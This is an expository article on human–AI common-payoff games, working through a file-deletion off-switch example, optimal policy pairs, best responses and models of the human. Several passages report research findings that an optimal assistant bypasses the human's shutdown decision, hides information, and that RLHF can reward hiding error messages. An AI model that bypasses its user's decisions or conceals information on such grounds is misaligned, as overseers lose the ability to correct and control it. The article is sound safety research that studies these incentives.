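# Optimal policy pairs and best responses in games where a human and an AI share a payoff

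## A game in which a human and an AI want the same thing but know different things

In a common-payoff Bayesian game, all players receive the same payoff but hold different private information, and each acts on what it has learned. AI safety researchers use these games to study a human, H, and an AI assistant, A, working on a common task. Because H and A share a payoff, they have no conflict of interest. When they do badly, it is because one of them lacked information or because they failed to coordinate their actions.

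### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. H wants to delete some files and asks A for help. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only H knows which. Another AI agent gives A deletion code, which is either legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0. A inspects the code and learns its type, but H never sees it. The four combinations of version and code type are equally likely.

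A moves first. It can run the code at once, wait for H's decision, or switch itself off. If A waits (Garber and colleagues also call this deferring), H either lets the code run or switches A off. Waiting costs nothing, and the code has the same effect whether A runs it unasked or H approves it. If the code runs, both players receive the payoff in this table:

| | A sees legacy code | A sees modern code |
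|---|---|---|
| **H sees version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **H sees version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the code does not run, both receive 0. If the code is compatible, it deletes the files and both receive 5 on the newer system or 3 on the older one, because the newer system deletes them faster. Modern code crashes the old system. Legacy code on the new system fails harmlessly without deleting the files.

Neither player can tell from its own observation what to do. Suppose A decided alone. Running legacy code yields +3 or −1 with equal probability, an average of +1, so A should run it, even though this is a mistake half the time. Running modern code yields −5 or +5 with equal probability, an average of 0, so A might as well do nothing. A then earns 1/2 on average over the whole game. H does better by herself, though not well. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she should refuse it,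 which forgoes the +3 when the code is legacy code. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she should approve it, even though legacy code then yields −1. If A always waits and H decides this way, they earn 1 on average.

If H and A could pool what they know, they would run the code in the two compatible cases and leave it alone in the other two, for an average of (3 + 5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. They cannot achieve this in the basic game because they cannot send each other messages. (Garber and colleagues also study versions with messages. If either player can report its whole observation, the other can decide with full information, and they can average 2.) Each kind of code, legacy or modern, should run on one version and not on the other. A cannot see the version, so it would have to leave the decision to H in both cases. But then H learns nothing from being asked and has to decide from the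 version number alone, which earns 1. How much of the gap between 1 and 2 the players can close depends on how well their policies fit together.

### The general definition

Garber and colleagues define a common-payoff Bayesian game for any number of players. With two players it has these parts:

| Part of the game | Notation | In the File Deletion Game |
|---|---|---|
| States | $s \in \mathcal{S}$ | the four pairs of version and code type |
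| Common prior | $P_0(s)$ | 1/4 for each state |
| Observations | $o^H, o^A$, with joint probabilities $\mathbb{O}(o^H, o^A \mid s)$ | H sees the version, A sees the code type |
| Actions | $a^H, a^A$ | H: approve or switch off; A: run, wait or switch off |
| Common payoff | $u(s, a^H, a^A)$ | the table entry if the code runs, 0 if not |

A random draw picks the state from the prior, then picks the observations from a distribution that depends on the state. Each player sees only its own observation and chooses an action. Both then receive $u$. In the File Deletion Game the state determines the observations, but in general they may be noisy, and one player's observation may give information about the other's.

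The File Deletion Game is sequential, since H decides only if A has waited. We can still write it in the form above by having H choose in advance what she would do if A asked her, and ignoring that choice whenever A does not ask. The order matters again for solution concepts that specify what H believes when A hands her the decision.

Everything in the table's middle column is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. So H knows that A can tell legacy code from modern code, and A knows that H knows this. The state that the draw picked and the players' observations are not common knowledge. The rules of the game also don't specify what A will do on seeing legacy code or how H will answer a request. Most of the disagreement over how to analyse such games is about what one may assume about how the players will act.

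### Policies and what to ask of them

A policy is a rule that gives a player's action for each observation the player might make. A deterministic policy for A is a function $\pi^A$ from A's observations to A's actions, and $\pi^H$ is the corresponding function for H. For example, "run legacy code, wait on modern code" is a policy for A. A has three actions and two possible observations, so it has nine deterministic policies. H has four deterministic policies. Policies may also be random, and Garber and colleagues assume that the two players randomise independently.

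The value of a policy pair is the payoff that the two players can expect, before either has observed anything, if they follow those policies:

$$V(\pi^H, \pi^A) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(S, \pi^H(O^H), \pi^A(O^A))\big].$$

Capital letters stand for quantities that are still random at that stage. If A always waits and H approves only on version 2.0, the code runs in the two states of the table's lower row, and the value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

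A best response is a policy that does as well as possible while the other player's policy stays fixed. For A, facing a given $\pi^H$, this means

$$\pi^A \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi^A} V(\pi^H, \hat\pi^A),$$

and the definition for H mirrors it. When A always waits, approving only on version 2.0 is H's best response.

An optimal policy pair is a pair whose value no other pair exceeds:

$$(\pi^H, \pi^A) \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi^H,\, \hat\pi^A} V(\hat\pi^H, \hat\pi^A).$$

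Here the maximum is over both policies at once, as if H and A had agreed on the best plan before the game.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair in which each policy is a best response to the other, so that neither player can raise the payoff by changing its own policy alone:

$$V(\pi^H, \pi^A) \ge V(\hat\pi^H, \pi^A) \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi^H, \pi^A) \ge V(\pi^H, \hat\pi^A) \quad\text{for all } \hat\pi^H, \hat\pi^A.$$

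The pair just described, where A always waits and H approves only on version 2.0, fails this test because A has a better reply to H, even though H has no better reply to A. When A holds legacy code, waiting leads to 0 on version 1.0 (H refuses) and −1 on version 2.0 (H approves), an average of −1/2, while running the code at once is worth +1. Optimal pairs always pass, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, because if one player could raise the shared payoff by changing only their own policy, the pair would not have been optimal. The reverse does not hold, since the File Deletion Game has equilibria that earn less than its best pair.

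### Where the model comes from

Economists developed most of this theory decades before anyone applied it to AI. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted a scientific treatment of organisations and began with a particularly simple kind, which he called a team. Radner and Marschak (1955) worked on the mathematics in *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper later published in a journal in 1962. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry, describes a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, defines the team problem as choosing a decision rule for every member, jointly and in advance. In his example, several managers each know only the stock of their own resource and must decide how much to send to a joint production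 process that needs all the resources in equal amounts. The best rule is for each manager to send the whole stock up to a ceiling, which is the same for all and can be calculated beforehand from the prior. An optimal policy pair is the two-member case of Arrow's jointly chosen rules.

The word "Bayesian" comes from a different line of work. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) studies players who may be rivals and do not know each other's payoffs. Each player's choice then depends on what he expects the other's payoffs to be, on what he thinks the other expects about his own, and so on in an infinite regress. Harsanyi avoided this regress by assuming that a lottery assigns all the private information at the start and that every player knows its odds. Those odds are the common prior, and game theorists call what a player learns from the lottery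 the player's type. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit any single prior. A team in the economists' sense is a Bayesian game in which all players have the same payoff.

The application to AI dates from 2016, when *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues) proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. Only the human, H, knows the parameters $\theta$ of the payoff function, which describe what she wants. The robot receives the same payoff as H without knowing what it rewards. Both players know the prior over $\theta$ and can see everything else. In one of the paper's examples, H makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes up to a hundred items. H's two items are worth little in themselves, but they matter because the robot can infer her preference from them. This gives H a reason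 to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the payoff doesn't explicitly reward either.

In that original form, A has no private information, since H sees everything A sees. Emmons and colleagues study the more general case in which each player observes only part of the world, and the File Deletion Game is an example. The version number plays the role of $\theta$, since only H sees it and it helps determine the value of running the code. The code type is A's private information. Garber and colleagues added private information for A to an earlier model, the off-switch game of 2017, in which H knows everything A knows and A can therefore always leave the decision to her. They wanted to find out whether A would still do so when it knew something she did not.

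### By which standard?

Suppose H is at her computer, on version 1.0, and A asks whether to run the code. If A's policy is to ask only about modern code, she should refuse, because approving would lose 5. If its policy is to ask only about legacy code, she should approve and gain 3. If A asks about all code, she can't tell from the request which kind it is, and refusing has the higher expected payoff. Even if she knows the payoff table and trusts that A wants the same thing she does, she also needs to know A's policy to choose well, and A needs to know hers.

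A solution concept is a criterion that singles out certain policies, or pairs of policies, as the answer to a game. The main solution concepts differ in what they assume about coordination between the players. Looking for the optimal policy pair assumes that the two players have somehow coordinated. Computing A's best response takes H's policy as given, perhaps from data on how people behave. Equilibrium analysis requires only that each policy be a best response to the other, so it admits some pairs that earn little. Analysts can also look for policies that work with a partner the player has never met and has no agreement with.

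Researchers disagree about what it means to solve an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) describe the optimal pair as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before H learns $\theta$. They say that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game, because a real assistant has to cope with uncertainty about what its partner will do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write that solving the game amounts to finding the team strategy with the highest expected return, which is the optimal pair. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, use the best joint policy as a benchmark. They let H and A learn over many rounds and measure how far the players' total payoff falls short of a fixed fraction of what the best pair would have earned on the same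 sequence of states.

That last use is to judge how well a pair has done, and for this it hardly matters whether anyone would actually play the optimal pair. It matters more when the aim is to predict behaviour. Garber and colleagues work out optimal pairs and best responses to find when an assistant would let a human switch it off. They use these because the results then apply to any learning algorithm that can find such policies. They add that an algorithm that fails to find them may behave differently, and they leave other solution concepts, such as perfect Bayesian equilibrium, to later work.

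## The case for the jointly optimal pair

When two players share a payoff, each policy pair has the same value for both of them, so all the pairs can be ranked and the highest-ranked pair is the best the two can do. When their payoffs differ, the best outcome for one is usually not the best for the other, and game theorists have to ask what each player would accept. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue from the shared payoff that a cooperative game has a well-defined optimal pair, and they treat it as the counterpart of the optimal policy in a problem with one decision-maker.

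Economists had long taken the same view of teams. Arrow chooses the members' rules together, so he doesn't need to ask separately what each member will expect of the others. Radner places team theory between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory. Several people act on different information, as in a game, but the theorist looks for the best rules, as for a single person.

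### The best pair in the File Deletion Game

With nine deterministic policies for A and four for H, the File Deletion Game has 36 deterministic pairs. One can find the best of them without working out all 36 values. Given a policy for H, A can choose its action for legacy code and its action for modern code separately, since it only ever sees one kind of code in a given game. This table lists A's best actions against each of H's policies, and the value of the resulting pair:

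| H approves | A's best action on legacy code | A's best action on modern code | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | run | any | 1/2 |
| only on version 1.0 | wait | run or switch off | 3/4 |
| only on version 2.0 | run | wait | 7/4 |
| always | run or wait | any | 1/2 |

In the best pair, A runs legacy code at once and waits on modern code, while H approves only on version 2.0. Legacy code then runs on both versions, for payoffs of +3 and −1, and modern code runs only on version 2.0, for +5. The value is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. No other pair earns as much, which confirms Garber and colleagues' finding that the optimum is unique.

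H follows the same policy as when A always waits, so the whole improvement from 1 to 7/4 comes from A. All of it occurs in one state, legacy code on version 1.0, where A gains the 3 that H would have lost by refusing. With legacy code on version 2.0, H would have approved, so the players lose 1 whether or not A asks. That loss is why the optimum is 1/4 below the 2 that they could earn with full information.

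Garber and colleagues interpret waiting as implicit communication. In the optimal pair, H can infer from a request for her decision that the code is modern. She would make the same choice on each version even if A asked about all code, so here the request makes her more certain without changing what she does.

If A followed a different policy, its message would change H's choice. Suppose that A waits on legacy code and switches itself off on modern code. A request now means that the code is legacy, so H should approve on version 1.0 and refuse on version 2.0. This pair is also a Nash equilibrium, but it earns only 3/4. The rules of the game don't determine what waiting means, but maximising over both policies at once selects the meaning that earns more.

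### Existence and deterministic policies

We can pick the pair with the highest value only if such a pair exists. A finite game has finitely many observations and actions, so it has finitely many deterministic policy pairs, and at least one of these has the highest value among them, $V^*$. We still have to check that the players cannot do better by randomising.

Suppose that A follows a random policy $\tilde\pi^A$, which chooses action $a$ after observation $o$ with probability $\tilde\pi^A(a \mid o)$, and that H independently follows a random policy $\tilde\pi^H$. Now imagine that before the game each player draws an action for every observation it might make, using these same probabilities, and then sticks to the result. This changes nothing about the game, since each player uses only the draw for the observation it actually makes, and that draw has the right probabilities. But each player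 is now following a deterministic policy that it picked at random. A picks a particular policy $\pi^A$ with probability

$$w^A(\pi^A) = \prod_{o} \tilde\pi^A\big(\pi^A(o) \mid o\big),$$

where the product runs over A's possible observations. The probability $w^H(\pi^H)$ has the same form. Since the players draw independently, the value of the random pair is

$$V(\tilde\pi^H, \tilde\pi^A) = \sum_{\pi^H,\, \pi^A} w^H(\pi^H)\, w^A(\pi^A)\, V(\pi^H, \pi^A).$$

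The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so this is a weighted average of the values of deterministic pairs. An average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so no random pair earns more than $V^*$. An optimal pair therefore exists, and it can be deterministic.

The formula also shows that if a random pair earns exactly $V^*$, then every deterministic pair with positive weight must earn $V^*$ as well. No deterministic pair earns more than $V^*$, so putting positive weight on one that earns less would bring the average below $V^*$.

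Garber and colleagues show differently that a deterministic optimum exists. They start from an optimal random pair and replace one player's policy at a time with a deterministic best response, which cannot lower the value. They state the stronger result, that every optimal random pair is a mixture of optimal deterministic pairs, but they only sketch its proof and leave out the last step. Their sketch also multiplies probabilities over all pairs of observations, which counts each player's draws more than once, so the weights need not add up to 1. The product above avoids this problem because it has one factor for each of a player's own observations. They do prove one consequence in full, that if only one deterministic pair is optimal, no random pair matches it. So in the File Deletion Game, the pair worth 7/4 remains the only optimum even when H and A may toss coins.

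Control theorists know the same result in geometric form. Saldi, Karıksız and colleagues (2019), in *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems*, describe the random policies of a finite team as a convex set whose corners are the deterministic policies. The expected cost is linear on this set, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) covers teams whose members act in sequence and may affect what later members observe. In these teams too, a deterministic policy can replace any independently randomised one without raising the expected cost.

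Both facts hold only under certain conditions. Existence can fail in infinite games. If a player may name any number below 1 and the payoff is that number, there is always a better choice. *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies* (2017) proves that optimal policies exist in a class of infinite teams, under regularity conditions on how observations depend on the state. Deterministic policies can be suboptimal if all team members must follow the same rule. Meshram (2021), in *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games*, mentions earlier work on symmetric teams in which the best strategy may be random. For example, two people who must go through different doors always pick the same one if they share a deterministic rule, but succeed half the time if each tosses a coin. H and A have different roles and may follow different rules,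 so this exception does not apply to them.

### Equilibrium, and the trouble with separate coins

In symbols, the proof that optimal pairs are Nash equilibria takes one line. If $(\pi^H, \pi^A)$ is optimal, then

$$V(\pi^H, \pi^A) \ge V(\hat\pi^H, \hat\pi^A) \quad\text{for all } \hat\pi^H, \hat\pi^A.$$

Setting $\hat\pi^A = \pi^A$ gives H's equilibrium condition, and setting $\hat\pi^H = \pi^H$ gives A's. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits this "obvious point" to a 1972 book by Marschak and Radner.

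Looking at one member at a time helps in finding optimal rules. In his example of managers who supply a joint production process, Arrow takes the other managers' rules as given and asks how much one manager should send. The process needs equal amounts of every resource, so sending a little more than $x$ increases output only if all the others send more than $x$. The expected gain per unit is the probability that they do, while sending the unit gives up the value $w$ it would have had in another use. The probability falls as $x$ grows, so the manager should keep sending until it drops to $w$ or the stock runs out. The best rule is therefore a ceiling, which reduces the choice of a whole function to the choice of a number.

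In team theory, a Nash equilibrium of a common-payoff game is called "person-by-person optimal". *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) calls this a weaker concept than the team optimum. The pair worth 3/4 in the File Deletion Game shows why, since improving on it requires both players to change their policies.

The converse of the result about random policies is also false. Every optimal random pair is a mixture of optimal deterministic pairs, but players who mix optimal pairs do not always get an optimal result. For example, if compatible code in the File Deletion Game earns 5 and incompatible code loses 1, whichever version H has, the game has two equally good conventions. In one, A runs legacy code and asks about modern code, and H approves only on version 2.0. In the other, A runs modern code and asks about legacy code, and H approves only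 on version 1.0. Both earn (5 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 9/4, and no pair earns more.

Suppose each player tosses its own coin to decide which convention to follow. Half the time the coins agree, and the pair earns 9/4. When they disagree, H approves the code she is asked about on exactly the version where it fails, and the expected payoff is (5 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4. The average is 3/2, less than the 2 that A could have earned by running all code without asking. Each player always follows its half of an optimal pair, but independent tosses sometimes produce mismatched pairs, which are not optimal.

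If both players could see the same coin, they would always match and earn 9/4. They cannot earn more than that with a shared coin, because whichever way it lands, they follow some policy pair, and no pair is worth more than $V^*$. Meshram compares the coin to a coordinator who mixes the members' actions without knowing anything about the state, and proves that a team gains nothing from one. A counsellor who knows what the members observed and sends them all a message can help, because the message carries information.

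### Why researchers study the optimum

No policy pair can earn more than $V^*$, so $V^*$ is an upper bound on the payoff from any other solution concept that selects policies for the same game. In the File Deletion Game, H and A earn at most 7/4 whether they play an equilibrium, A responds to a human who makes mistakes, or both follow rules that need no agreement. The gap between 2 and 7/4 is a loss that even perfect players bear because they have information they cannot share, while any shortfall below 7/4 is due to how they play.

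The bound applies to a particular game with particular means of communication. Emmons and colleagues suggest studying communication equilibria, which allow for a mediator who receives reports from the players and recommends actions. A mediator who learned both the version and the code type could help H and A earn 2. Quantum physics provides another exception. Suppose two players each see a random bit and answer with a bit, and they succeed if their answers differ exactly when both saw a 1. No ordinary policy pair succeeds in more than three cases out of four, even if the players flip private or shared coins. Saldi and colleagues show that players in games of this type can do better by making measurements on a shared quantum system, although neither learns what the other saw. This exception hardly matters for a person at a computer and an AI assistant, but it shows that the bound depends on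 an assumption about how the players can correlate their actions.

Optimising over both policies also takes into account that H may want to change her behaviour because A is watching. Earlier models of assistance treated the human as part of the environment, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this leaves out her incentive to teach. They illustrate the incentive with an example in which H earns $\theta$ for each paperclip and $1 - \theta$ for each staple, and every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. H makes two items, and then A makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

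Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that she likes staples slightly better. Two staples earn her 1.02, and one item of each kind earns 1.00. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. But the robot would then infer only that she prefers staples, perhaps by a lot, and it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

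When H prefers staples, making two of them yields a total of $92(1 - \theta)$, while making one of each yields 51, so one of each is better once $\theta$ exceeds 41/92. By symmetry, when she prefers paperclips, one of each is better until $\theta$ reaches 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report this same range for the optimal pair. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly $\theta = 0.5$. Teaching raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, but an analysis that fixed H's policy as ignoring the robot could not have found this gain.

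Results on optimal pairs can also tell us about AI systems that do not exist yet, because they are not tied to one training method. For the same reason, they can separate problems inherent in a task from problems that a method introduces. Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs a piece of software on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. If A turns on logging first, H will see whether it worked. H then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would earn −1/2 on average, so she should not run it, and the players earn 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success, and they earn 1/2 on average. In the optimal pair, therefore, A turns on logging, which lets H see when the installation has failed.

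Optimal play in the logging example reveals errors. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, can reward an AI for hiding error messages. The shared goal alone therefore does not explain the hiding, and the training method may be a cause.

In another of their examples, optimal play involves hiding information. H asks for a list of available software versions. Only A knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it cannot send her a message, but it can remove entries from the list. The optimal policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that H can install any version she still sees. A hides these versions even though it shares H's goal and neither player makes a mistake. Emmons and colleagues hope that studying such cases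 will help distinguish between good and bad reasons for an assistant to withhold information. Garber and colleagues find something similar with the off switch. In the File Deletion Game, A bypasses H's decision although they have the same goal.

Such a finding is stronger if it covers every optimal pair rather than only some of them. The File Deletion Game has only one optimal pair, so any assistant that reaches the optimum must run legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues also prove that if H knows everything A knows, then A always waits in some optimal pair. Waiting therefore need not lower the shared payoff, but a trained assistant is not guaranteed to wait, because there may be other optimal pairs in which it doesn't.

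Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care about A bypassing H even when this maximises H's payoff. First, it is useful to know when an AI has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good in the case at hand. Second, the model's payoff function may capture only what H acts to maximise, or come as close to that as the formalism allows, without representing everything she cares about. A pair that is optimal by that function could then be bad for her. The second reason is a good one for caution, but it also weakens the claim that the model describes a perfectly aligned assistant, because if the payoff function leaves out something H values, maximising it is not the same as wanting what she wants.

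### Coordination in advance, and other assumptions

Proponents of this approach acknowledge its main weakness, which is that it assumes perfect coordination in advance. Computing both policies centrally assumes that someone can program both players to carry them out. This is possible for a robot but not for a person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption clearly infeasible in reality. They do not regard finding the optimal pair as solving the game, and conclude that such pairs are "only part of the story". They still see a use for the computed policies in training people to be better teachers. In their view, it remains to be explained how two independent actors come to adopt policies that are best responses to each other.

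For this caveat they cite Boutilier's *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, which describes a difficulty beyond choosing between equally good pairs. In a game with several steps, players decide what to do now by estimating how much each later situation is worth. If a situation requires coordination, its worth depends on whether the players will coordinate when they reach it. An analyst who assumes that they will coordinate may send them into situations that turn out badly. Boutilier proposes including the players' coordination mechanism in the description of the state, so that they can account for it when they plan.

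A common-payoff game can be treated as a problem for one decision-maker who chooses everyone's actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is correct for a central planner but fails for agents that learn separately, because it preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will aim for. In the modified game with two conventions, the planner's answer is 9/4 whichever convention it picks, but two players who choose separately also need to know which convention that was.

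Some optimal pairs also require people to behave oddly. Emmons and colleagues describe an H choosing between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. A will later have to choose for her between a machine of this type and one built for graphics chips, and does not know which type she prefers. H could tell A through her present choice, taking the first computer if she prefers graphics chips and the second if she doesn't. This would be part of an optimal pair, but only if H and A had already agreed on the code. H would also have to ignore which of the two computers she likes better. Emmons and colleagues consider such a strategy implausible, so they also ask what A should do if H picks her favourite whenever her choice does not affect the state of the world. This amounts to adding a theory of human behaviour to the optimality criterion.

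Both of the more recent papers also mention computation as a limit, since optimal pairs can be very hard to find. Garber and colleagues list further assumptions in their model: asking H does not reduce the payoff, the game lasts one round, H is rational and both players have identical payoffs. They expect some of these to fail in practice, but argue that if an assistant has reasons to bypass its user even under such favourable conditions, designers should not count on good incentives in worse ones. This works as an argument that the problem can arise, but it is less informative about how often it will. Garber and colleagues leave open whether examples like theirs are common in the real world.

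## The case for the best response to a given human policy

The designers of an AI assistant can choose A's policy but not H's. This suggests that they should find out how people behave, or make a reasonable guess, and then look for the policy that does best given that behavior. If H will never play her half of the optimal pair, A's half may be a poor choice.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, built a theory of assistance on this basis. In their model, the user has a goal that the assistant cannot see, such as cooking a dish or opening a folder. Her policy "need not be optimal in any sense", and the assistant maximises the total reward given that policy. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, took the same approach with an assistant that helps a player build houses in the video game Minecraft. They fixed a model of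 the player and trained the assistant to do as well as possible with that model.

Taking H's policy as given also determines which convention A should follow. In the version of the File Deletion Game with two equally good conventions, A has no reason to prefer either based on the rules alone. But if data show that H approves only on version 1.0, A's best response is to run modern code and ask about legacy code, and the pair earns the full 9/4.

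### Computing a best response in a one-shot game

When H's policy is fixed, A can find the best action for each of its observations $o^A$ separately, in three steps.

1. Find the probability of each combination of state and H's observation, given what A has seen:
$$P(s, o^H \mid o^A) = \frac{P_0(s)\,\mathbb{O}(o^H, o^A \mid s)}{\sum_{s',\, \hat o^H} P_0(s')\,\mathbb{O}(\hat o^H, o^A \mid s')}.$$
2. Compute the expected payoff of each action, using H's policy to predict what she will do:
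$$Q(o^A, a^A) = \sum_{s,\, o^H} P(s, o^H \mid o^A) \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid o^H)\, u(s, a^H, a^A).$$
3. Choose an action with the largest expected payoff.

This works because the value of the pair is the average of $Q(o^A, \pi^A(o^A))$ over A's observations. Each term depends on only one of A's choices, so maximising every term maximises the average. Garber and colleagues use this argument to prove that a player always has a deterministic best response.

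Suppose that H approves only on version 2.0. Whichever code A sees, both versions are equally likely, which gives these expected payoffs:

| A's action | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Run | (3 − 1)/2 = 1 | (−5 + 5)/2 = 0 |
| Wait | (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 | (0 + 5)/2 = 5/2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

A should run legacy code and wait on modern code. The value is (1 + 5/2)/2 = 7/4.

A does not need to know H's exact policy to find this best response. Suppose H approves with probability $p$ on version 1.0 and $q$ on version 2.0. Waiting is then worth $(3p - q)/2$ on legacy code and $5(q - p)/2$ on modern code. If $q > p$, waiting is worth more than 0 on modern code and less than $p$ on legacy code, so A does better by running legacy code, which is worth 1. A's best response is therefore the same for every H who is more likely to approve on version 2.0 than on version 1.0. If A is unsure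 which of several policies H follows, it can respond to the average of their approval probabilities, because the expected payoff is linear in these probabilities.

H can compute her best response to a given policy of A in the same way, but her choice affects the payoff only if A waits. She therefore has to condition on having been asked. Suppose that A waits with probability $x$ on legacy code and $y$ on modern code. When she gets a request, the probability that the code is legacy code is $x/(x+y)$, so approving is worth

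$$\frac{3x - 5y}{x + y} \ \text{ on version 1.0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-x + 5y}{x + y} \ \text{ on version 2.0}.$$

She should approve on version 1.0 if $3x > 5y$, and on version 2.0 if $5y > x$. If A always waits, the differences $3x - 5y$ and $5y - x$ equal −1 and +2, the averages she would use if she ignored the request. If A waits on only one kind of code, the differences equal that code's payoffs, so, as before, she should approve on version 2.0 if the code is modern and on version 1.0 if it is legacy code. If A never waits, she never gets to choose, so all her policies are equally good responses.

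Finding a best response takes little computation. With three actions and 20 possible observations, A has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but it needs to compute only 60 expected payoffs to find the best one. In general, the work grows no faster than the product of the numbers of states, observations and actions, so it is polynomial in the size of the game. Garber and colleagues give this as one reason to study best responses, since finding an optimal pair can be much harder.

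### Models of the human

Computing A's best response requires a human policy. The simplest model in use is the AI-unaware human, who decides from her own observation alone and draws no inference from what A did. In Garber and colleagues' definition, she approves an action if its expected advantage over not acting, given only $o^H$, is positive, and refuses if it is negative. In the File Deletion Game she approves only on version 2.0, so A's best response to her achieves 7/4, the value of the optimal pair.

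She reaches the optimum only because of the numbers in this game. Suppose that legacy code on version 2.0 has a payoff of -6 instead of -1. The AI-unaware human now expects to lose 1/2 by approving on version 2.0, so she refuses on both versions, and A can't earn more than 0 with her. In the optimal pair, A switches itself off when it sees legacy code and waits when it sees modern code. H infers from a request that the code is modern and approves on version 2.0, and they earn 5/4. The AI-unaware human loses this entire gain because she ignores what she could infer from a request.

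Garber and colleagues connect H's AI-unaware policy to level-$k$ models from behavioural economics. In these models, a level-0 player acts at random, and a higher-level player gives a best response to a partner at some lower level. If A acts at random, it is equally likely to wait on either type of code, so H learns nothing from a request and her best response is the AI-unaware policy. H is then at level 1, and an A that gives a best response to her is at level 2. Garber and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand tended to play at these two levels.

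A Boltzmann-rational human makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often. The probability that she chooses an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$\pi^H(a \mid o^H) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^H(o^H, a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^H(o^H, a')\big)}.$$

Here $Q^H$ is the value of the action as she sees it, and $\beta \ge 0$ measures how rational she is. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfect rationality. Suppose that in the original File Deletion Game she values approving at −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, as the AI-unaware human does. With $\beta = 1$, she approves 27% and 88% of the time, respectively. A's best response is still to run legacy code and wait on modern code, but the value falls to about 1.26.

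Researchers can also fit a model of the human to data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of a human player. The two models trained only to maximise reward predicted people's actions badly and built too fast. After ten minutes they had finished at least 99% of a house, while the human subjects had finished 80%. Models trained to imitate the recordings predicted single actions much better, but their small errors accumulated, and they finished only 30% to 41%. A third kind, called piKL, searches for actions that earn reward but stays close to what the imitation model would do. These models finished 66% to 75% of a house and predicted single actions almost as well as pure imitation. Laidlaw and colleagues used one of the piKL models to train the assistant they later tested with people.

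### Repeated interaction

When H and A act many times, A can learn about H's preferences from her actions. If H's policy is fixed, A's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of one decision-maker who acts repeatedly without seeing the whole state. The hidden part of the state is $\theta$, which describes H's preferences or goal. In each round, A acts, H chooses an action with probabilities $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, and the world changes. Since A knows these probabilities, it can treat H's choice as a random event in its environment.

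H's choices also serve as evidence about $\theta$. If A believes that $\theta$ has probability $b(\theta)$ and then sees H take action $a^H$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta')}.$$

In one game that Fern and colleagues used, the user crosses a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold, and the assistant opens doors for her. Suppose the three goals are equally likely, and she goes north with probability 0.9 if she wants wood and 0.3 if she wants food or gold. After she goes north once, the probability that she wants wood is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.6. If the same probabilities apply in the next room and she goes north again, it rises to 0.82.

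To respond optimally, A has to weigh the immediate payoff of each action against what it might learn by taking it. Fern and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect on the world. This means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But the games in their proof are unusual, because the user's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help her. In ordinary tasks, people's first few steps often reveal their goals.

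Fern and colleagues therefore use shortcuts. One is to compute how good each action would be if A knew the goal, then average over the possible goals using A's current beliefs. This amounts to assuming that all doubt will disappear after the next step, so A never acts just to learn something. When the goal is very unclear, A often prefers to do nothing.

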